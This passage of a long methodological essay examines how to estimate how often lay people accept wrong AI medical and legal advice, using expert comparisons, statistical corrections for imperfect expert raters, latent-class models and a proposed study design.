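The published counts also cover all the questions that CORA got wrong, which account for 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right on 48 of these before seeing CORA's answer and on 31 afterward, so their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. This 18-point fall is similar to those among lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. It shows that bad advice can make specialists much less accurate on questions they often answer correctly without it.

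Training people to use AI may not prevent this. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even after such training.

### Errors that persuade experts too

When expert verdicts are the reference standard, comparing them with lay verdicts misses every error that both groups accept. The example of 1,000 answers, in which lay raters accept 60 of the model's 100 errors, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the experts are no longer perfect and accept 40 of the 100 errors, including 35 that the lay raters also accept, while still accepting all the right answers.

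| | Experts never err | Experts accept 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the experts identify | 100 | 60 |
| Errors that lay raters accept and experts reject | 60 | 25 |
| Errors that both groups accept | 0 | 35 |
| Apparent false acceptance rate | 60% | 42% |

The lay raters behave the same way in both columns, but the paired count falls from 60 to 25. The 35 errors missing from the count may be the most dangerous, because a patient who asked a specialist about them could get the same wrong answer.

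Changes in the paired count over time can mislead for the same reason. If a new model's citations led experts to accept 50 of the 60 errors that lay raters accept, the count would fall to 10. The model would look safer, although lay people would accept as many wrong answers as before and experts would catch fewer.

Having experts answer before they see the AI's advice would reduce this problem, but they would still miss errors that match their own mistaken beliefs. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were already wrong on 44 of the 92 decisions for which CORA was wrong, and only the answer key revealed those errors.

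## Legal advice: lay trust and lawyers' checks

The skin diagnosis experiments could compare people's decisions with an image's label or an answer key, but legal questions seldom have an answer key. No published study appears to have asked both lay people and lawyers to judge the same AI legal advice. Lay ratings and lawyers' grades come from separate studies, and combining them gives at best a wide range for the share of advice that is persuasive but wrong.

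### How willing lay people were to act on AI advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. With help from legal professionals, the researchers prepared 18 short questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts on a Reddit forum. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered all of them. A different lawyer answered the questions in each area, without seeing ChatGPT's answers or knowing how the study would use their own. One of the three lawyers was also a co-author.

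In the first experiment, 100 participants each read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half the participants saw a label naming the source of each answer. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new participants.

| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
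|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |

When people didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice. With labels, the difference was not significant, mainly because the lawyers' advice was rated higher than it was without them. The labels did not seem to put people off ChatGPT, since its ratings were also slightly higher with labels. The evidence that labels changed the preference is weak (*p* = 0.04, with a Bayes factor of only 1.58).

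In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. They scored 0.59 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer about 59% of the time. Participants in the first two experiments may therefore have sometimes guessed the source correctly, but they can't have known it reliably.

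Length and ease of reading, the usual explanations for a preference for AI writing, don't fit well here. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, and scored as harder to read on a readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge while models often sound too confident, but they tested neither explanation.

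### Why these ratings give no error rate

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate. The three lawyers wrote their own answers, and no independent lawyer reviewed ChatGPT's. The study therefore measures trust, and its results alone cannot show how often ChatGPT made errors that lay people missed. If ChatGPT's advice was better than the lawyers', people were right to prefer it.

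Some of the published answers conflict. One person asked about a council that had rejected their metal fence and demanded a basic timber one. ChatGPT cited planning law and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its color or material unless the property is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence the law allowed. But the person didn't say where the house was, so even this conflict doesn't prove ChatGPT was wrong.

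Lawyers could still grade these answers, because Schneiders and colleagues released all of them along with the individual ratings. Real conversations would be even more useful. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people, 1,428 of whom had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of these, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 shared their conversations. The researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the chatbots' replies. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, so some of the others may have believed an error at first and then found the correct information elsewhere.

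In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts about AI legal advice. A minority of users verified the advice by comparing several models' answers, and some asked Reddit communities to evaluate it before acting. These checks can't replace a lawyer's, because they reveal only the errors that somebody notices, and the aim here is to measure the ones users miss.

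*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, covers studies of invented content in general-purpose models, errors in commercial research tools, preferences between AI and human answers in teaching, and the checking of citations. None of these studies pairs lay ratings with lawyers' ratings. The nearest equivalent, which did not involve AI answers, is a study by Sommers and Furth-Matzkin described in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025). They asked lay people and legal professionals the same questions about contracts. Lay people considered hidden fees unfair but still thought the contracts enforceable, while the professionals were more skeptical. A lay person with that belief might accept an AI's wrong statement that a hidden fee is binding, even if the AI stated it plainly.

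### What lawyers find in AI answers

The best-known error rates are for systems that newer ones have replaced. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), Dahl and colleagues reported in 2024 that models gave false answers to 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of questions about US federal court cases. Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools, which look up documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the tools' error rates at 17% to 33%.

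Lawyers have since graded newer systems, and the results vary widely by task. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 US legal research questions with reference answers. Three specialist legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI answered them. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each response without knowing its source. Legal Cheek (2025) reports that the AI products averaged about 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%.

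Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. The average would be 80% if every answer earned four-fifths of the marks, or if one answer in five earned nothing and the rest were perfect. The lawyers had a lower average than the AI products but fewer zero scores. Vals AI thinks the lawyers' shorter answers lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer. It also discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer.

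Law professors were even more favorable. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors of contract law wrote answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours. They then compared pairs of answers without knowing their source and chose the one they would rather give a student. They preferred answers from two Google systems to their colleagues' answers in about 75% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful, meaning likely to mislead students or hinder their learning.

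A low rate of harm flags is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors which answers they preferred, not whether the answers were correct, and didn't require them to look up every authority an answer relied on.

Evaluators who did check the cited laws and precedents found far more errors. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) covers 189 answers by models including OpenAI's o3. An annotator examined every mention of a law or precedent and marked it as a hallucination if, for example, its quoted content contradicted the original source. The annotator marked 66.9% of the mentions of precedents and 14.8% of the mentions of laws as hallucinations. These percentages don't measure how many answers were wrong, since an answer could reach the right conclusion despite citing an invented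 precedent.

An exam in Poland gives a stronger hint of what lay readers might miss. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote a judgment for a test taken by prospective members of the country's National Board of Appeal, and an official committee graded the results. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, but the committee thought the style and language exceptionally good. Lay readers can appreciate the style but usually can't check the provisions, so they would plausibly have accepted these judgments, although none rated them.

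A real case cited for something it doesn't support is harder to spot than an invented case. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking commercial research tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. Such a tool may give a plausible answer and cite a real case that does not support it. A reader who checks only that the case exists will be wrongly reassured.

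Automatic checkers have the same weakness. *From Process to Evidence* describes a test on legal briefs with planted citation errors. The most sensitive system found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content.

### Combining verdicts on different answers

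Suppose that lay people accept a share *a* of a model's answers, and that lawyers find a share *e* wrong in a different sample of its answers to the same kinds of question. The persuasive-but-wrong share can't be larger than either *a* or *e*. It also has a minimum. Lay people reject a share of 1 − *a*, and even if everything they reject is wrong, they still accept the rest of the wrong answers, which make up *e* − (1 − *a*) of the total. Therefore:

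max(0, *a* + *e* − 1) ≤ persuasive-but-wrong share ≤ the smaller of *a* and *e*

If lay people accept 80% of answers and lawyers find 30% wrong, the share lies between 10% and 30%. For 1,000 answers, the two extremes look like this:

| | Lay people reject only wrong answers | Lay people reject only right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 300) | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers rejected (of 700) | 0 | 200 |
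| False acceptance rate | 33% | 100% |
| Persuasive-but-wrong share | 10% | 30% |
| Average gap | 10 points | 10 points |

In the first case, lay people are good judges who miss a third of the errors. In the second, they miss every error and reject only correct answers. The average gap is 10 points in both cases because it equals *a* + *e* − 1, the lower limit of the range.

Multiplying the two figures gives 24%, but that assumes lay people accept right and wrong answers equally often, which the study should test. Recruiting more lay people or lawyers would make *a* and *e* more precise, but only paired ratings can narrow the range, because they show which answers the two groups judge differently.

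The width of the range is the smallest of *a*, 1 − *a*, *e* and 1 − *e*. The range is therefore narrow when lay people accept almost everything, as they did in the paired medical ratings of GPT-3's answers, or when the model is rarely wrong. If lawyers found only 5% of answers wrong and lay people still accepted 80%, the persuasive-but-wrong share would lie between 0% and 5%, but the false acceptance rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

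The legal studies don't provide enough data for even this calculation. Schneiders and colleagues report average ratings rather than the share of answers people accepted, and Vals AI reports scores with partial credit rather than the share of answers that were wrong. The two studies also used questions from different countries.

The UK consumer organization Which? had experts score six AI tools on 40 questions, some of them legal. The scores combined accuracy with qualities such as clarity and relevance. In a separate Which? survey of 4,189 adults, about half of AI users said they trusted the answers to a great or reasonable extent. These results can't supply *a* or *e*, because the survey measured trust in AI answers in general rather than acceptance of particular answers, and the experts' scores don't give a separate error rate.

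### Why lawyers' verdicts are hard to use as the truth

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if an authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case. The same sentence can be right in one state and wrong in another. In the Vals AI study, scores were 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. Two of the test questions themselves named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products caught one of these mistakes, but Vals AI found it only at the end of the grading.

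Changes in the law cause similar problems. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three AI tools on Indian contract law. Meta AI often applied rules from before an amendment, while rating its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A lawyer unaware of the amendment could approve the same answer. A lawyer who grades an old answer by current law may also reject advice that was correct when the model gave it.

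Questions from the public also leave out facts that determine the answer. In the study by Schneiders and colleagues, one question was about a driver ticketed under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and described the section as a ban on obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 instead, and noted that it wasn't entirely clear whether the man had been driving a car. If that presumption was wrong, the lawyer's advice may be wrong too. A grader would need to see the ticket, or else decide whether to mark an answer down for not questioning the name. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that models may build their answers on such mistaken premises.

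Lawyers can also disagree when they have all the facts. Salinas and colleagues point out that two opposing answers to a legal question can both be good. Their professors agreed with one another about 77% of the time on policy questions, but only about 65% on hypothetical cases and points of doctrine. If two professors independently chose the AI's answer 75% of the time, they would agree in 62.5% of comparisons (75% × 75% + 25% × 25%). Salinas and colleagues see a shared professional standard in these results, but they compare the professors' agreement with the lowest level that the AI's win rate allows. That is an easier test than comparing it with the level expected from independent choices.

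When lawyers disagree about whether an answer is wrong, a lay person who accepts it has not necessarily missed an error. A lawyer's assessment is more reliable when it rests on whether a case exists and what the court decided, since another lawyer can look these up.

### Professionals who did not check

Court filings show that legal training doesn't protect lawyers from AI fabrications if they don't look things up. Hicks reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. The count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The database listed 690 cases in mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,184 on October 10, 2026 (Vaquill,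 2026).

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but experienced lawyers make the same mistake. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court in England, apparently after an AI answer appeared in an internet search. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a California attorney from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

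An invented case is one of the easiest legal errors to catch, because a search of court records will usually show that it doesn't exist. Lawyers who miss one would be even less likely to notice that a real case does not support the claim it is cited for. If a study used such lawyers as its expert raters, its paired count would leave out the errors they missed. Researchers therefore need to know what the experts checked as well as their qualifications.

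The origin of a false citation is not always clear. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted not checking enough but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that a commercial tracker of AI incidents listed the case anyway. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

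None of these counts can be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. The counts also leave out every false citation that neither the judge nor the opposing side looked up.

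## Statistical errors in the method and designs that avoid them

In the first section's example of 1,000 answers, the paired count came to exactly 60 because the experts never made a mistake. But real experts make mistakes. Lawyers have cited invented cases in court, and physicians grading AI answers on HealthBench disagreed in more than a fifth of cases.

Suppose again that a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and that lay raters accept 810 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. This time the experts accept 20% of the wrong answers and reject 5% of the right ones, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the lay raters' mistakes. On average, the experts will then divide the answers that lay raters accept as follows:

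| | Lay raters accept | Experts reject | Experts also accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 40.5 | 769.5 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 870 | 88.5 | 781.5 |

The paired count, which is the number of answers that lay raters accepted and experts rejected, is 88.5, although lay raters accepted only 60 wrong answers. Nearly half of the count is right answers that the experts rejected by mistake. The count also leaves out 12 wrong answers that both groups accepted.

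With *e* for the model's error rate, the general formula is:

Paired disagreement = *e* × (lay false acceptance rate) × (1 − expert false acceptance rate) + (1 − *e*) × (1 − lay false rejection rate) × (expert false rejection rate)

In the example, this is 10% × 60% × 80% plus 90% × 90% × 5%, or 8.85%. The second term grows as the model improves, because there are more right answers for experts to reject by mistake. In the next table, only the model's error rate changes.

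| Model's error rate | True persuasive-but-wrong share | Paired disagreement | Part of the paired count that is right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 17.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 6% | 8.9% | 46% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 82% |

The experts' two kinds of mistake happen to cancel when the model's error rate is 30%, but at 2% the paired count is more than four times too high. A model that never erred would still seem to fool lay raters in 4.5% of its answers. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the same problem in early work on computer diagnosis, where the computer's error rates looked too high because researchers treated a physician's diagnosis as correct.

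Experts and non-experts may also misjudge the same answers. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, medical tests can share errors because they work in similar ways or because they all depend on how severe the condition is. Similarly, both groups are more likely to miss a subtle error in an AI answer, just as tests are more likely to miss a mild case of a disease.

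If the mistakes overlap as much as possible, all 20 wrong answers that the experts accept are among the 60 that lay raters accept, and all 45 right answers that the experts reject are among the 90 that lay raters reject. The paired count is then 40. If the mistakes overlap as little as possible, it is 105. The same error rates can therefore produce any count from 40 to 105.

Shared mistakes also make the group under study look more accurate than it is. In a numerical example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases seems to detect 96% when researchers compare it with an imperfect test that tends to miss the same patients.

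### Adjudication

One remedy is to send the disputed answers to a more careful panel. If the panel never errs, it will confirm 48 of the 88.5 as wrong and clear the other 40.5. The corrected count is still too low because nobody has rechecked the answers that both groups accepted.

The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against discrepant resolution, the practice of rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. In one of its examples, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients but are both wrong about 7 of those 211, and rechecking only the other 9 patients would miss these errors. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate error rates from such rechecks, even with a perfect standard. Dumitrache and colleagues rechecked only disagreements in their studies of medical sentences.

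Researchers can fix this by also rechecking a random sample of the agreements. In the example, if they rechecked 200 of the 781.5 answers that both groups accepted, they would find about three errors. Each represents almost four errors among all the accepted answers, which accounts for the missing 12. The estimate is rough because a sample of this size could easily contain one error or six, which would make the corrected total about 52 or 71.

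Having several experts judge every answer also helps. If three experts vote and make their mistakes independently, the majority will accept about 10% of the wrong answers and reject fewer than 1% of the right ones. The paired count falls to about 60, with 54 real errors and 6 right answers. But experts with the same training may share mistakes, and voting cannot remove those. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in studies of satellite images. Researchers can still use disagreement to find cases that need another look.

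The FDA recommends that a panel set its standard independently of the results of the test under study. In a comparison of lay and expert judgments, this means the adjudicators should not know which answers the lay raters accepted.

### Correcting for known error rates

Researchers can also measure how often their experts err and correct the count. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) explains why the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have a disease, and gives the adjustment. The same reasoning applies to the answers that lay raters accept. With *s* for the experts' false rejection rate and *b* for their false acceptance rate:

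Persuasive errors = (paired count − *s* × number of answers lay raters accept) / (1 − *s* − *b*)

In the example, this is (88.5 − 5% × 870) / 0.75, or exactly 60.

To estimate *s* and *b*, researchers can mix planted errors and verified right answers into the experts' workload. The final estimate depends heavily on *s*, and would rise from 60 to 81 if the calibration put *s* at 3% instead of 5%. Measuring an *s* of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 verified right answers. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the model's own. If the experts missed only 10% of them, the final estimate would fall to 53.

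Such corrections also require the two groups' mistakes to be independent, as *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* notes. If the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the formula would turn the paired count of 40 into an estimate of about minus 5 errors. That estimate is obviously wrong, but a smaller overlap would produce a wrong number that looked plausible.

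A more cautious approach is to report every value that fits the data. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) develops this approach for medical tests. In the example, if we know the experts' error rates but assume nothing about overlap, there could be anywhere from 44 to 100 persuasive errors. If we also assume that lay raters accept at least half of the errors that experts accept, the minimum rises to 54. The range is still wide, but narrower than the unpaired data in the section on legal advice would give.

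### Latent-class models

Latent-class models estimate error rates without a trusted standard by inferring the truth about each answer from the pattern of agreement among raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records. Applied to AI answers, the procedure starts with a provisional verdict on each answer, such as the majority vote. It uses these verdicts to estimate each rater's error rates, then revises the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

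Hui and Walter showed that two raters are enough if they judge two sets of cases with different shares of positive cases. There are six unknowns, which are the share of positive cases in each set and two error rates for each rater. Each set gives a two-by-two table of verdicts with three independent numbers, so the two tables together give the six numbers needed to solve for the unknowns. Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found 3.0% and 3.3%.

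In a study of AI answers, the two sets could come from an older and a newer model. But the method assumes that raters have the same error rates on both sets. This is doubtful if the newer model no longer makes obvious mistakes, because lay raters would accept a larger share of its errors.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses a model applied to expert and lay verdicts, those of the judge and the jury in 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges 1%. It also estimated that judges convicted no innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so that estimate is almost uninformative. Spencer also doubts the assumption of constant error rates, because some cases are harder than others.

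The most serious problem arises when all the raters share a weakness. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong answers are so convincing that every rater, including the experts, accepts them exactly as often as right answers. Lay raters accept 90% of these and 15% of the other 40, so they accept 60 of the 100 wrong answers overall. The votes can't distinguish the 60 convincing errors from right answers, so the model will classify those errors as right.

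| | Truth | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Lay false acceptance rate | 60% | 15% |
| Persuasive-but-wrong share | 6% | 0.6% |

The estimate is ten times too low, and adding raters with the same weakness would make it more precise but no more accurate. A test of how well the statistical model fits the data would not reveal the error, because the fit is perfect. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues examined such tests on medical data in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* and found problems with relying on them.

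The same failure occurs with real data. Spencer describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different ways, whether they had ever received a bad grade. According to university records, 26% of those who had received a D or an F did not admit it on the first question. The latent-class estimate was 2%, presumably because people who left out a bad grade once tended to do so again. For three hearing tests, the model underestimated all six error rates. Its estimate of one test's false positive rate was 13%, while comparison with a trusted standard gave 40%. The hearing data come from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when raters' mistakes are not independent.

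Language models used as judges also share weaknesses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the reference standard. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Shared errors lowered the panel's accuracy by 8 to 22 points across three datasets. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of that loss.

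More elaborate latent-class models allow for shared mistakes, but researchers have to choose how to model them. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) reports a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different assumptions can fit the data equally well but give different error rates. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results for a range of models.

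Even a flawed latent-class model may be better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found this in simulations of medical tests, even when the tests' mistakes were not independent. But these models are most likely to miss the errors that everyone accepts as correct, which are the errors of most interest here.

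### Different uses of the rating scale

When raters give scores instead of verdicts, one group may simply score more generously. Suppose lay raters and experts give these average scores out of 5:

| | Lay raters | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

If 10% of the answers are wrong, the lay average is 0.62 points higher than the expert average. Most of this gap is generosity, since lay raters score even the right answers 0.5 points higher. They score wrong answers 1.7 points higher, and subtracting the 0.5 leaves 1.2 points, which is a better measure of how far lay raters failed to mark errors down.

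This subtraction assumes that lay raters are equally generous to right and wrong answers. They may not be, because the maximum score of 5 limits how generous they can be to good answers. Raters who use only the top half of the scale would also produce a large remainder, even if they noticed every error. And 1.2 points can't be converted into a number of missed errors. Asking raters whether the answer is correct is simpler.

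### Choosing answers that experts rejected

Many studies save money by showing lay raters only a selection of answers, including some that experts gave low scores. Some of those low scores will be mistakes, and these will tend to rise on a second reading, an effect called regression to the mean.

In the example, a single expert rejects 125 answers, of which 80 are wrong and 45 are right. If researchers show these to lay raters and treat them all as wrong, lay raters will accept 88.5 of them, so the false acceptance rate will appear to be 71% instead of 60%. A second expert with the same error rates would reject only 66 of the 125.

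To avoid this, researchers can select answers using one expert's verdicts and measure them using another's. Of the 66 answers that both experts reject, 64 are wrong, and lay raters accept 61% of the 66. This method works only if the errors experts catch are typical. If they are also the easiest for lay raters to spot, the estimate will be too low. Random sampling avoids both problems.

Shekar and colleagues used physicians' scores to select their 30 inaccurate medical answers, so some answers may have been included only because the physicians graded them unusually strictly. Combining four physicians' grades reduces this effect but does not remove it.

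### One rater or a majority

A study with several lay raters per answer can report how often individuals accept wrong answers or how often the majority does. These are different quantities. If each of five independent raters accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.6, then:

- an individual accepts it 60% of the time;
- the majority accepts it 68% of the time;
- at least one of the five accepts it 99% of the time.

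The majority can also accept fewer errors than its members do individually. Suppose raters accept half of the errors with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The individual rate is still 60%, but the majority accepts 58%. The gap between the two rates depends on how acceptance varies between answers, so one rate cannot be calculated from the other.

The individual rate is the relevant one for people who consult a chatbot alone, and the majority rate for companies that train their models on majority votes.

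### Repeated ratings and rare errors

Ten people who judge the same answer do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, because a convincing error is likely to fool many of them. If *m* people judge each answer and the correlation between their verdicts on the same answer is *ρ*, the effective number of verdicts is:

Effective number = total number of verdicts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose ten lay raters judge each of 100 wrong answers and accept them 60% of the time. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of ±3 points. But if *ρ*, the correlation between verdicts on the same answer, is 0.3, the verdicts give as much precision as about 270 independent ones, and the margin is ±6 points.

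Treating raters' votes as independent can change whether a study finds a significant difference. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten language-model judges compare pairs of answers and repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs. In one category of questions, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did so in 52%. Human raters' mistakes may overlap less than models' do. Kohli's figures for the effective number of raters are 4.0 to 5.8 for people and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

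Verdicts by the same person are also related, since some people accept almost everything. Shekar and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for each participant rating several answers. Researchers can account for both kinds of overlap by including effects for raters and for answers in the model.

The number of wrong answers often limits precision more than the number of raters. A study of 500 outputs with a 5% error rate has 25 wrong answers. With one rater per answer, a false acceptance rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ±19 points. If *ρ* is 0.3, ten raters per answer would reduce the margin to about ±12 points, but no number of raters could bring it below ±10. With one rater per answer, a margin of ±10 points requires about 92 wrong answers, or more than 1,800 outputs.

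### Making expert verdicts go further

Few studies can pay experts to judge thousands of outputs. Prediction-powered inference reduces the cost by combining a small number of expert verdicts with a large number of automatic ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

Estimate = *λ* × (average prediction for unchecked answers) + average of (expert verdict − *λ* × prediction) for checked answers

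The number *λ* sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose lay raters have judged 10,000 answers, and a language model predicts which of them are both wrong and accepted. Experts check a random 500. With *λ* set to 1, the calculation might go as follows:

| | Persuasive but wrong |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction for the 9,500 unchecked answers | 9.0% |
| Model's prediction for the 500 checked answers | 9.4% |
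| Experts' verdict on the 500 checked answers | 6.2% |
| Estimate: 9.0% + (6.2% − 9.4%) | 5.8% |

The model overestimates, but the checked answers show by how much. For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are biased, as long as the experts check a random sample. If the predictions are good, the estimate is also more precise than one based on the 500 verdicts alone.

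Poor predictions can make prediction-powered inference far less precise. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on human preferences between model answers, using 100 human labels. The basic version had an average squared error of 0.495, compared with 0.0014 for the labels alone. Rescaling the automatic scores to match the labels removed the problem, but the result was only about 2% better than using the labels alone. Choosing *λ* carefully also limits the loss of precision, because a value near zero gives the predictions little weight.

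Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the automatic judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Prediction-powered inference also corrects the automatic verdicts toward the experts' verdicts, including their mistakes. With the fallible experts in the main example, its estimate would converge on 8.85% instead of 6%.

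Researchers can also have experts check a larger share of the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose an automatic judge marks 1,000 of 10,000 answers as suspicious, and experts check 500 of those and 500 of the other 9,000. Each error found among the suspicious answers counts as 2, and each error found among the rest counts as 18. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods based on this weighting. It also notes that ordinary confidence intervals are generally unreliable if researchers use the results so far to decide when to stop checking, and that intervals called confidence sequences avoid this problem.

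### A study design

A study that avoids most of these errors would start with a random sample of a model's answers to real questions. The sample should include difficult and ambiguous questions, because leaving them out makes raters look more accurate than they are. A sample of 2,000 answers with an error rate of 5% would contain about 100 wrong ones.

Lay raters and experts would judge the same answers without knowing their source or the other group's judgments. Everyone would answer a separate question about correctness before rating qualities such as clarity. Raters could say they were unsure. The FDA advises against discarding such responses. One option it suggests is to calculate the results twice, counting these responses first as acceptances and then as rejections.

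Before the judging begins, the researchers would write down what counts as an error, including whether omissions count. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying vague instructions for classifying political texts increased agreement among human coders. A clear definition also prevents experts and lay raters from answering different questions, as the physicians and lay raters did in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

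Two experts would independently work out their own answer to each question before reading the model's. They would then judge the model's answer, naming each error and the evidence for it. A third expert would settle their disagreements and recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agreed. At six minutes per verdict, the first two experts would need 400 hours in total. To measure how often the experts erred, the study would mix in answers with planted errors and answers verified as correct.

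Researchers who want to measure the effect of training should give lay raters and experts the same time and materials. They could also test how much time and materials matter by randomly assigning some people in each group to two minutes with no sources and others to 20 minutes with a search engine. If lay raters with 20 minutes caught most of the errors, the main problem would be haste.

Each answer would also appear in two versions, the model's own and a plain rewrite with the same claims. The versions would be assigned to lay raters at random, as in the skin diagnosis experiments. With five lay raters for each version and a correlation of 0.3, the false acceptance rate for each version would have a margin of error of about ±6 points. Detecting a small effect of presentation would require more wrong answers.

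The researchers would publish every verdict with the answer it concerns, and report false acceptance and false rejection separately. They would calculate margins of error by resampling whole answers instead of single verdicts. When comparing two models, they would also report results for the questions both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

### Standards for answers that experts cannot judge

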